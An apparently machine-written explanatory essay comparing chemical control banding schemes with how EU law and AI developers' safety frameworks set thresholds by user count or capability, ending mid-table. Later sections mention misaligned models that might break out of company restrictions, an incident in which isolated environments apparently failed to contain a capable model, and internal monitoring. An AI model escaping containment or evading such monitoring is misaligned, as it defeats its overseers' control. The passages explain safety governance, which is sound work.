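The data sheet for citox, the invented liquid in HSE's 1999 example, lists R21/22 (harmful on skin and if swallowed), which belongs to hazard group B, and R36/37/38 (irritating to the eyes, airways and skin), which belongs to group C. The higher group counts, so citox is in group C. The Tough Lacquer Company uses 50 to 100 litres per batch at medium volatility, which is exposure band EP3. Group C and EP3 each count as 3, so the sum is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, which is control approach 3, containment.

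Comparing the concentrations leads to the same choice, containment. The target range is 0.5 to 5 ppm. General ventilation would leave 50 to 500 ppm, engineering control 5 to 50 ppm, and containment 0.5 to 5 ppm.

Citox is in group C only because of R37, the code for airway irritation. Without R37, its codes for harm on skin and if swallowed would put it in group B, since irritation of the eyes and skin alone belongs to group A. The company could then use engineering control. Scheffers and colleagues found the equivalent modern code, H335, anywhere from group A to group C in the schemes they compared. HSE's main example therefore depends on one of the codes that experts find hardest to place.

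HSE notes that a contained system would also reduce the risk of fire, which the table does not cover. Citox vapour can catch fire above its flashpoint of 36 °C if something ignites it, and the reactor runs at 50 °C.

If the company began to add citox by the cubic metre, it would fall in one of the two cells where the table is stricter than the formula. The formula would still give containment, but the table would require expert advice.

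### Acetone by the litre

The health codes on a supplier's data sheet, Sigma-Aldrich's *Acetone* (2020), put acetone in group A. Acetone used in litres is in EP3 whether its volatility is medium or high, so the formula gives 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. But this row has the exception for high volatility, and acetone is almost exactly on the border between the two.

Acetone has medium volatility by the fixed room-temperature borders, so a user of the booklet would choose general ventilation. But its vapour pressure rises with temperature, and a few degrees can take it past 25,000 Pa, the border for high volatility. *Acetone* (2024), a safety card from the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), gives 24,000 Pa at 20 °C, just below the border. *Acetone incident management*, a British government sheet, gives 231 millimetres of mercury at 25 °C, which is about 30,800 Pa and well above the border.

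Warming a workshop by five degrees therefore changes the recommendation from general ventilation to engineering control, which is nominally ten times stronger, even though the vapour pressure rises by less than a third. HSE tells users to choose the higher volatility when in doubt, so engineering control is the safer choice.

The choice of data sheet can make an even bigger difference. The hazard classification on acetone's IPCS card leaves out drowsiness, which the card lists only as a symptom, but includes "May cause respiratory irritation", the wording of H335. That would put acetone in group C, and using litres of it would need containment, with a target range of 0.5 to 5 ppm. Acetone's British limit is 500 ppm, a hundred times the top of that range. An employer should go by the supplier's classification, which gives group A. Still, two competent summaries of the same well-known solvent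 lead to controls at opposite ends of the range that a firm could install without an expert.

### Sodium hydroxide pellets by the kilogram

Sodium hydroxide, or caustic soda, is a strong alkali used in cleaning and soap-making. Fisher Scientific's *Sodium hydroxide* (2023), a data sheet for the pellets, lists H314 (severe burns) and H290 (corrosion of metals). H314 puts it in group C. Pellets that don't break up have low dustiness, so using kilograms of them falls in EP2. The sum is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so the firm needs engineering control.

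IPCS's *Sodium hydroxide* (2010) adds the hazard statements "Harmful if swallowed" and "May cause respiratory irritation". Unlike with acetone, these change nothing, because H314 has already put the substance in group C. The result is also the same for a tonne of pellets and for litres of a solution in water, which HSE treats as a liquid of low volatility. If the firm bought a fine powder, the sum would rise to 3 and the firm would need containment.

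The target range for dust is 0.01 to 0.1 mg/m³. HSE's limit for sodium hydroxide is 2 mg/m³ averaged over fifteen minutes, with no eight-hour limit. General ventilation is predicted to keep the concentration at 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, so it could satisfy the legal limit unless brief peaks went well above that range. The table is stricter because a hazard code for burns also lowers the target airborne concentration.

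The greater danger with pellets is probably skin or eye contact, especially once they are wet. Substances that cause burns also belong to group S, so the firm needs both the extractor and the advice on gloves and other protection. H290 does not affect the hazard group, but it is worth checking before the firm chooses the metal for its ducts.

### Toluene by the litre

Toluene has codes in three hazard groups. IPCS's *Toluene* (2023) lists harm to the lungs if swallowed, skin irritation and drowsiness, which are in group A. Possible damage to the nervous system after long exposure is in group C. "Suspected of damaging fertility or the unborn child" (H361) is in group D, the highest of the three, so toluene is treated as group D. Toluene has medium volatility at room temperature, which puts the use of litres of it in EP3. The sum is 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, so the firm needs an expert.

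Group D's target is below 0.5 ppm. HSE's eight-hour exposure limit for toluene is 50 ppm, a hundred times higher, and its fifteen-minute limit is 100 ppm. Both limits come from the January 2020 edition of the list, which HSE still gave as the latest in February 2026. The American guideline value on the IPCS card is 20 ppm, forty times the top of group D's target range.

The choice of benchmark changes the control by two steps. For litres of toluene, engineering control should keep the concentration in the air between 5 and 50 ppm, which meets the British limit. Containment should lower it to between 0.5 and 5 ppm, at most a tenth of the limit, but this is still too high under the scheme.

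The exposure limit has the advantage of depending on evidence about toluene itself, whereas the target is a default for every substance with a code in group D. But Jones and Nicas argue that limits partly reflect what industry can afford, so a limit of 50 ppm may be less protective than it looks, and the gap doesn't prove that the target is too strict. For a solvent as well studied as toluene, an expert would probably start from the legal limit, measure the air and then decide how much further to reduce exposure. A firm using an obscure solvent that carries H361 and has no exposure limit would have only the scheme's 0.5 ppm target to work from.

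### Moving a task across the table

An employer who doesn't like the result can sometimes change the task instead of buying the control. HSE's booklet suggests using a substance from a lower hazard group, a less dusty form or a liquid with a higher boiling point, or running the process at a lower temperature. The 2017 guide also recommends the method for comparing possible substitutes.

Replacing a fine powder with pellets has the following effect, according to the published table.

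| Group | Grams | Kilograms | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stays at 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| B | stays at 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| C | 2 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
| D | 3 to 2 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 3 |

Replacing fine powder with pellets helps most when a firm uses tonnes of a group B or C substance, because the control drops by two steps. Group C pellets need only an extractor, where the powder needed an expert. Granules help much less. By the kilogram they are in the same exposure predictor band as fine powder, so only group A gains, and by the tonne no group does. Glocolor, the printing firm in HSE's other example, could have moved from engineering control to general ventilation only by buying its group B pigment as pellets, but its ink needed a fine powder.

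Cooling a process often doesn't change the control approach either. If the Tough Lacquer Company ran its reactor at 20 °C instead of 50 °C, citox would still have medium volatility. By HSE's boiling-point rule, its volatility becomes low only below about 17 °C, and the company would then need engineering control instead of containment. The air would probably become cleaner well before that point, but the control approach in the table would still be containment.

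Changing the substance can move a task further. If a firm replaces litres of toluene with litres of acetone, the hazard group drops from D to A, and the control changes from expert advice to engineering control or general ventilation. But acetone evaporates far more readily. At 25 °C, air saturated with toluene contains about 37,500 ppm, or 750 times the British legal limit. Air saturated with acetone contains about 304,000 ppm, or 600 times its limit. Relative to these limits, it is almost as easy to overexpose someone to acetone as to toluene.

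The main reason to switch is therefore the difference in the kind of harm. Avoiding a suspected danger to unborn children may well justify the change, but the firm shouldn't assume it can then do without extraction. Acetone also has a lower flashpoint than toluene (−18 °C against 4 °C), so the fire precautions have to be at least as good.

Replacing a liquid with a less volatile but more hazardous one can leave the control approach unchanged, because the slower evaporation offsets the greater hazard in the matrix. For example, litres of a medium-volatility liquid in group B need engineering control, and so do litres of a low-volatility liquid in group C. HSE still generally advises against this kind of substitution. One good reason is that the lower exposure depends on the conditions of use. If someone heats or sprays the group C liquid, more of the more harmful substance gets into the air.

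A firm can also qualify for a less strict control approach without making anyone safer. The matrix uses the amount per batch, so a firm that uses 5 litres of toluene in one batch needs an expert, but if it splits the same 5 litres into fifty batches of 100 millilitres, it needs only containment. Opening the container fifty times may expose workers to more vapour.

A poorly tested substitute is a more serious problem. The 1999 booklet puts every substance without a code from groups B to E into group A. Replacing litres of a well-studied group C solvent with an untested liquid of medium volatility would therefore lower the recommended control from containment to general ventilation. HSE tells users to ask the supplier about substitutes, and the useful question is whether anyone has looked for harms the data sheet doesn't list.

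## How other control banding schemes measure exposure

COSHH Essentials predicts exposure from the amount of a substance in use and its dustiness or volatility. Some other control banding schemes take into account how long a task lasts, what ventilation the workplace already has or how many people do the work. Some of the earliest schemes do not estimate exposure.

| Scheme | What the exposure estimate counts | Counts workers? | Result |
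|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical banding (1996) | Nothing | No | Level of containment |
| COSHH Essentials (1999) | Amount; dustiness or volatility | No | Control approach |
| CB Nanotool (2008) | Amount, dustiness, frequency, duration, number of workers | Yes | Control approach |
| CHARM, Korea (2012) | Measured concentration or, failing that, amount and dustiness or volatility; existing ventilation | No | Whether present controls are acceptable |
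| Seirich, France | Dustiness or volatility, type of process, existing ventilation; sometimes amount and duration | No | Priority for action |

### From hazard straight to containment

In the scheme that Naumann and colleagues published in 1996, the hazard alone decides the control. According to Zalk and Nelson, drug companies had traditionally set an exposure limit for each active ingredient, but turned to a new method because ingredients were becoming more potent. Naumann and colleagues sorted the ingredients into five categories by their toxic and pharmacological effects. They matched each category to equipment and procedures known to control exposure, and supported the matches with many air measurements.

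The idea of control banding came from the biosafety levels for laboratories, which run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for microbes such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory's level depends mainly on the organism. Quantity matters less than it does for a solvent, because a microbe can multiply after it infects someone.

A hazard-only scheme needs no judgement of dustiness or volatility, and a firm cannot get a weaker control by splitting its batches. But it requires the same control for a gram as for a tonne. Under HSE's matrix, a group C substance may need anything from general ventilation to expert advice, depending on the task. Without an exposure estimate, the designers would have to choose one of these controls for all tasks. A single control suits a drug factory that contains most of its processes anyway, but it would be expensive for a small printing firm.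 Group E is the only group for which COSHH Essentials sets the control by hazard alone.

### The CB Nanotool

*Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment* (2008) describes a scheme for people who work with engineered nanoparticles, which measure less than 100 nanometres in at least two dimensions. Paik, Zalk and Swuste piloted it at two American research laboratories. At the time, few nanomaterials had exposure limits, and scientists disagreed about whether to measure the particles by mass, number or surface area.

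The CB Nanotool gives each task a severity score and a probability score, both out of 100. Severity has 13 factors. The nanomaterial itself can add up to 70 points: 10 each for surface chemistry, shape, diameter and solubility, and 7.5 each for cancer, reproductive harm, genetic damage and skin harm. The same substance in its ordinary form can add the other 30.

The tool gives an unknown factor 75% of the maximum score. If users know only that a task involves nanoparticles, both scores are therefore 75 and the tool recommends containment. This is a clear advantage over COSHH Essentials, which can put an untested substance in group A.

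The probability score has five factors.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Dustiness or mistiness | None: 0 | High: 30 |
| Amount used | Up to 10 mg: 6.25 | Over 100 mg: 25 |
| Employees with similar exposure | 1 to 5: 0 | More than 15: 15 |
| Frequency | Less than monthly: 0 | Daily: 15 |
| Duration | Under 30 minutes: 0 | Over 4 hours: 15 |

*Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool* (Zalk, Paik and Swuste, 2009) added asthma to the severity factors and rebalanced some of the points, but did not change the probability factors.

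A matrix turns the two scores into one of four controls: general ventilation (1), a fume hood or local extraction (2), containment (3) or specialist advice (4). The original has four probability columns, but the first two are identical and appear here as one.

| Severity | Probability 0 to 50 | Probability 51 to 75 | Probability 76 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 25) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium (26 to 50) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
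| High (51 to 75) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very high (76 to 100) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the rows are numbered 1 to 4 and the columns 1 to 3, the control number is the row number plus the column number minus 2, with results below 1 raised to 1 and results above 4 lowered to 4. HSE's matrix follows almost the same formula. However, each step in HSE's scheme represents a tenfold change in concentration, while the Nanotool's points are expert judgements of importance with no fixed relation to concentration.

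To make metal foams in one pilot task, researchers weighed metal nanoparticles inside a glove box and mixed them with polystyrene spheres and water. They used 400 milligrams (25 points) of a very dusty powder (30 points), once a week (10 points), for one to four hours (10 points). No more than five people did the work (0 points). These points add up to a probability score of 75. With a severity score of 65, the recommended control was containment, which the glove box already provided.

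If a sixth person joined the team, the probability score would rise to 80 and the tool would recommend specialist advice. Using more powder would not raise the score, because 400 milligrams is already in the highest-scoring range for amount. Another pilot task used 60 grams of ceramic nanoparticles, 150 times as much, and also scored 75. Paik and colleagues chose these ranges for small-scale research and note that large-scale manufacturing may need different ones.

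The number of workers has no effect when dustiness is "none", because the tool then puts the task in the lowest probability band regardless of the other factors. For example, a task with carbon nanotubes fixed to a silicon base involved 11 to 15 people and scored 55 points, which would normally have meant containment, but the tool recommended only a fume hood or local extraction.

### Why more workers score more points

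Paik and colleagues reason that an exposure is more likely when more people do a task. This is true of the group as a whole. Suppose each worker independently has a 5% chance of a serious exposure in a given year. The chance that at least one worker has a serious exposure is about 23% in a team of five and 56% in a team of sixteen, although each worker's own chance is still 5%.

The tool adds 15 points when a team grows from five workers to sixteen, and the same 15 points when a task lengthens from under half an hour to more than four hours. The longer task could increase one person's intake more than eightfold, while the larger team need not increase anyone's. Scoring frequency and duration therefore makes the tool a better guide than COSHH Essentials to what one worker inhales over time, but scoring the number of workers does not.

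Experts at an international workshop questioned the weight given to this factor. Zalk and colleagues replied that they had built the tool for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has many researchers with varied working habits. They accepted that the weight may be wrong for an organisation with only a few workers, which could give those points to other factors. The point about habits is reasonable, since a larger team is more likely to include someone careless. But training or supervision might reduce the chance of a lapse more cheaply than a stricter enclosure would.

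The tool's results have held up fairly well. For 27 further tasks at Livermore, the tool recommended the same controls hygienists had already chosen in 16 cases, stricter ones in eight and more lenient ones in three. *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* covers 28 activities at two research institutions and reports that the recommended controls kept exposure within established limits or background levels. This is good evidence that the controls protect laboratory workers, but it does not justify counting workers, because a tool that always recommended containment might pass the same test.

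Counting workers can also cause errors when researchers use the score to estimate individual exposure. *Longitudinal follow-up of health effects among workers handling engineered nanomaterials* used the Nanotool's risk level as a stand-in for each participant's exposure. Two people who breathed the same air could therefore fall into different exposure categories because one had more colleagues. Such errors would tend to make any real link between exposure and illness harder to detect.

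Most other schemes leave out the number of workers. *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles*, by Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues, compares eight tools and lists it as an input only for the Nanotool. Users of Stoffenmanager Nano, another of the eight, enter whether more than one person is doing the task at the same time, but this is probably because a colleague working nearby can add dust to the air a worker breathes. A third tool, NanoSafer, uses the size of the room and its air changes to estimate exposure both near the process and further away. It can therefore distinguish a small storeroom from a large hall, which COSHH Essentials cannot, but the user has to supply much more information.

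### CHARM and existing ventilation

The Korean Occupational Safety and Health Agency developed CHARM (Chemical Hazard Risk Management) in 2012. If a firm has air measurements, the exposure band depends on the ratio of the measured concentration to the legal limit. Otherwise, the firm bases the band on the amount of the chemical and its dustiness or volatility, as in COSHH Essentials, and adjusts for existing ventilation. The firm then multiplies the exposure band by a hazard band to judge whether its present controls are acceptable.

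In *Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management*, Shin and Byeon point out that CHARM uses "exposure" to mean both a concentration in air and that concentration divided by an exposure limit. The ratio already takes the hazard into account, so CHARM counts the hazard twice when it multiplies the ratio by a hazard band based on the same limit. Two substances each measured at half their limit can therefore get different scores.

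Shin and Byeon propose a revised method that adds scores instead. When a firm has no measurements, local extraction takes one point off the exposure score and containment takes off two. The total shows how many levels the firm should move up from its present control.

Kilograms of pellets in hazard group C score 3 for hazard and 2 for exposure. The total is 5 with general ventilation and 4 with local extraction, so the firm should go up two levels or one, to containment in both cases. If the process is already contained, the total is 3 and the firm can keep its present control. The result for these pellets is one step stricter than in HSE's table. HSE ignores existing controls because counting them could make an extractor already in use look unnecessary, but this scheme avoids that problem.

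The adjustment depends on the equipment working well, but Jones and Nicas's degreasing results suggest it often does not. A firm with a broken extractor would still subtract a point. Shin and Byeon are also inconsistent about how well extraction works. One point corresponds to a tenfold cut in exposure, but the part of their method that uses air measurements assumes only a threefold cut.

Shin and Byeon's data from 1,164 Korean workplaces suggest why existing controls matter. For solids, the typical measured concentration was only about 40% higher in EP4 than in EP2, whereas HSE's scheme predicts a hundredfold difference. For liquids, the typical concentration rose steeply from EP1 to EP3, then fell in EP4 to about a tenth of the EP3 level. Firms that use the largest amounts may well have the best controls, but Shin and Byeon could not check this because they had no information about controls.

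COSHH Essentials recommended expert advice at all 1,164 workplaces because every substance in the sample belonged to group E. At 915 of them, the average measured concentration was no more than 5% of the legal limit. CHARM, which used the measurements, gave its highest risk level to only 19 workplaces. Firms that have measurements gain a lot from using them, but COSHH Essentials was built for firms without any.

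### The French method

The French method uses five inputs for inhalation exposure: the product's dustiness or volatility, the type of process, the ventilation, the daily amount and the duration. *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings*, by Aachimi and colleagues, describes how the Seirich software multiplies the five input scores by a hazard score. The result puts each work situation into one of three priority bands. More than 30,000 people use the software.

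The amount of product matters only if the process disperses it into the air, as spraying does, and duration matters only if the most severe harm comes from repeated exposure. A short task therefore gets no reduction when the main danger is sudden poisoning, whereas HSE's fifteen-minute rule can reduce the control for such a task. The method also covers dust and fumes created by the work, which COSHH Essentials cannot band.

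At a company that insulates house fronts, workers filled gaps between polystyrene boards with either silicone sealant or expanding foam. Both products got the same exposure levels, with 3 litres of sealant and 7 litres of foam in the same amount class. The sealant had no hazard statements and was rated a moderate priority. The foam, which can cause asthma and may cause cancer, was rated a very high priority, and the action plan required the company to replace it.

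The plan came from an occupational hygienist who reviewed the scores. The main disadvantage compared with COSHH Essentials is that the scores don't lead directly to a control, whereas the COSHH Essentials result does, often with an advice sheet. A small firm that learns only that a task is high priority still has to work out what to do about it.

Aachimi and colleagues leave out the number of workers because, they argue, it does not change how severe the harm is. This is a good reason to ignore it when judging whether a worker is safe, but a less convincing one when ranking which situation to deal with first. If two tasks have equal scores, and two people do one while fifty do the other, improving the second would normally protect more people. They do call the number of workers important for managing risk, but a firm that relies on the priority bands has to consider it separately.

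### Exposure per person and the number of people exposed

COSHH Essentials estimates the concentration of a chemical in the air that one worker breathes. The number of people who breathe that air is a separate quantity, and ranking workplaces by it can reverse the order given by concentration.

Suppose two workers in one workshop breathe 100 ppm of a solvent, and forty workers in another breathe 20 ppm. If the top of the target range is 50 ppm, only the first workshop would need better control under COSHH Essentials. Multiplying the concentration by the number of workers gives 200 for the first workshop and 800 for the second, so the second would get higher priority.

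The right order depends on how the substance causes harm. If it harms nobody below 50 ppm, only workers in the first workshop are at risk. If it is a carcinogen with no safe level, and the risk rises in proportion to the dose, the second workshop would have four times as many expected cases as the first. Each worker in the first would still run five times the risk of a worker in the second, so the second workshop's larger total does not justify leaving the two workers in the first unprotected.

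The number of people who use an AI model likewise shows how many people are exposed, but not how much each person is exposed to.

The Nanotool adds points for the number of workers to points for each worker's exposure, so having fewer workers can offset a high exposure. If six people do a task that scores 80, the laboratory can lower the score to 75 by taking one person off the task. In the metal foam example, the recommendation would then drop from specialist advice to containment, although the other five would breathe the same air. A firm can avoid this by choosing the control based on each worker's exposure and using the number of workers to decide which task to improve first.

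## Where AI rules count users and where they count capability

Two European Union laws use thresholds based on the number of users. The AI Act treats at least 10,000 business users as a sign that an AI model has wide reach, and the Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users. AI companies' own safety policies depend mainly on what a model can do in tests.

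### Reach in the EU AI Act

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. If a model is in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, its developer has extra duties to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. On this wording, reach counts only when the risk comes from high-impact capabilities, so a popular model with modest abilities would not pose a systemic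 risk.

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if a technical assessment shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. A developer can calculate this figure before the model has any customers. But it measures capability only indirectly, because better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. EY (2025), a consultancy, notes that the Commission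 can also designate a model below the threshold.

The Commission bases such a decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of them concern the model itself, such as its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Two concern users:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
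- the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no threshold.

Training a model with more than 10^25 operations puts it in the systemic-risk class unless the developer can show it is an exception. Reaching 10,000 business users settles only one of the criteria for that class, and the Commission still has to make what Recital 111 calls an "overall assessment".

Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it to a single bank. Another uses a tenth as much computation, and 40,000 European businesses sign up for the result. The EU AI Act presumes that the bank's model has high-impact capabilities. The second model isn't classed as having systemic risk unless the Commission designates it. The Commission could cite the model's impact, but the developer might object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

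A model can therefore enter the stricter class by having many users, but having few users doesn't by itself take it out. In COSHH Essentials, by contrast, using less of a substance can lead to a milder control for every hazard group except E.

Recital 111 also allows thresholds that take account of how a developer puts a model on the market or how many users it may affect, but the 10^25 presumption is based on neither. A designation doesn't have to depend on user numbers either. In its guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the European Commission explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

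The business-user figure is also a rough measure of reach. A two-person design studio and a bank with 50,000 staff each count as one business user, although the bank may give the model to thousands of people. Firms that download open weights without registering may not be counted.

The Commission can adjust the computation threshold without the full legislative procedure, according to an official Q&A republished by ITM (2025), a German law institute. It may need to, because a fixed number of operations will cover more models as chips become cheaper, including models well behind the most advanced.

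### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest tier applies to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and undergo independent audits.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that no other AI chatbot had been placed in this tier before. ChatGPT averaged 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for the tier. The Commission added the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day, bringing the total to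 28 services, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026).

PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that all three services declared their own user numbers and have until the end of December 2026 to comply. ChatGPT is so far above the threshold that even a large counting error would not have changed the result, but an error could matter for a service with 44 or 46 million users.

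Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service with 46 million users is in the same tier as one with 159 million. The largest services may still have more to do in practice, because the Act requires each service to fit its measures to its own risks.

The DSA threshold doesn't depend on the underlying model's abilities. If OpenAI put a much weaker model behind ChatGPT, the service would stay in the tier as long as enough people used it, while a far more capable chatbot with 40 million European users would fall outside it. A user count suits some of the DSA's aims better than others. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives removing illegal content as an example of ChatGPT's new duties, and how much of that content people see does depend on how many use the service. The user count is a poorer guide to whether a model could help one person attack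 a power grid.

The DSA also counts the users of a service, whereas the AI Act classifies the model. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models to build their own products. People who use only those products are not ChatGPT users, so the 159 million probably understates how many Europeans use OpenAI's models.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the designation to have far-reaching effects on AI companies' products and on the EU's rules. They think many open questions will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

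### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Safety policies written by AI developers start from capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include capability thresholds, which are the points at which particular abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

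OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. The table shows what OpenAI requires at High.

| Area | What the model can do at High | Safeguards required |
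|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
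| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wants protection against misalignment for internal use in cybersecurity because a model with strong hacking skills might break out of the company's restrictions.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the threshold depends on what a model can do, but some safeguards depend on where OpenAI uses it. Security controls apply during development, since a thief who copied the model's weights could use it without OpenAI's restrictions. Protection against misuse is required only when people outside the company get access. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans a release.

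"Large-scale" internal use is the closest the thresholds come to a measure of reach. OpenAI gives no number for "large-scale", which could refer to how many copies of the model are running or how many employees use it.

Releasing a model's weights counts as a significant change in how OpenAI deploys it, and can require a new assessment even if the company has already assessed the same model as a chatbot. A plan to release the weights can also affect the assessment before anyone has downloaded them, because OpenAI's testers should then consider training the model further, as anyone who downloads it could.

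No threshold in OpenAI's framework depends on the number of users. A chatbot that can help a novice make a biological weapon needs protection against misuse whether OpenAI offers it to a thousand people or a hundred million. Who the users are matters more, because OpenAI can justify a release by showing that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. It could do this by giving access only to a small group of vetted laboratories.

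OpenAI could still decide that a larger release needs stricter safeguards. For each proposed deployment, it has to identify the ways severe harm could occur and assess how well the safeguards would prevent it. If it relies on monitors to catch malicious users, for example, they have to do so before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A team that can investigate every suspicious account among 10,000 users may not be able to do so among 100 million.

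### Safeguards before any outside users

In 2026, OpenAI restricted models that had no users outside the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company gave two reasons. One was a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

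For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with access to tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, so safeguards can require substantial computing power even for purely internal use.

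OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later released models at this level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's November assessment, which rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

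EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring has also expanded, and by 18 November covered all internal uses involving tools and most other internal and external uses. According to the same report, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

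A rule that counted only outside users would have required none of the August measures. Some of OpenAI's triggers did depend on use, namely whether a model had tools and what kind of work it was doing. These triggers resemble COSHH's exposure estimate more than a user count does, because they reflect what the model could affect during a particular task.

### The EU code of practice and OpenAI's risk tiers

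Developers can use the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. METR (2025) published a template for a developer's framework, based mainly on that chapter. The template includes sections on identifying risks and setting risk tiers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's framework under the code and also covers California's law on advanced AI. It has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. The tier descriptions cover a model's abilities and don't mention the number of users. In the weapons category, a Tier 2 model can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous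 new one.

After placing a model in a tier, OpenAI considers the model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. Two models in the same tier can therefore get different safeguards if OpenAI offers one to the public and the other to selected customers. The framework has no rule for how much the release strategy should change the safeguards.

The framework's fourth category is harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has no detailed tiers for it and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The number of people affected matters a great deal in this category, but counting users might miss it, because a political campaign that uses a model to write messages for a million voters counts as one user.

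The framework does define harm partly by a number of people, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least about $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Whether a model meets that definition need not depend on how many users it has, since one malicious user could be enough and a model with a hundred million users might never meet it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

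Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability level to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A dangerous model could therefore need safeguards during training, before it had any users.

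Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework, and released a substantially revised version on 24 February. The version that took effect on 8 July is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. The notes on AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix. Risk reports leave more room for judgement than a fixed match between levels and safeguards, and Anthropic could in principle use them to weigh how widely it offers a model. They also make it harder for outsiders to predict which safeguards a given model will get.

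Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model's abilities could pose a severe threat without further safeguards. On its *Frontier Safety* page, the company commits to checking for these levels throughout a model's life, including before public release. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduced "tracked capability levels" for some kinds of risk in April 2026. A model that reaches one of these levels, where the risk is significant but not yet critical, gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. This security matters however many customers a model has, because a single theft of the weights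 puts the model beyond the developer's control.

Google DeepMind has added a step to its capability scale, much as COSHH Essentials has several hazard groups below the most severe. DeepMind's scale has no matching steps for the number of users.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it measures | How reach counts | Combined with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
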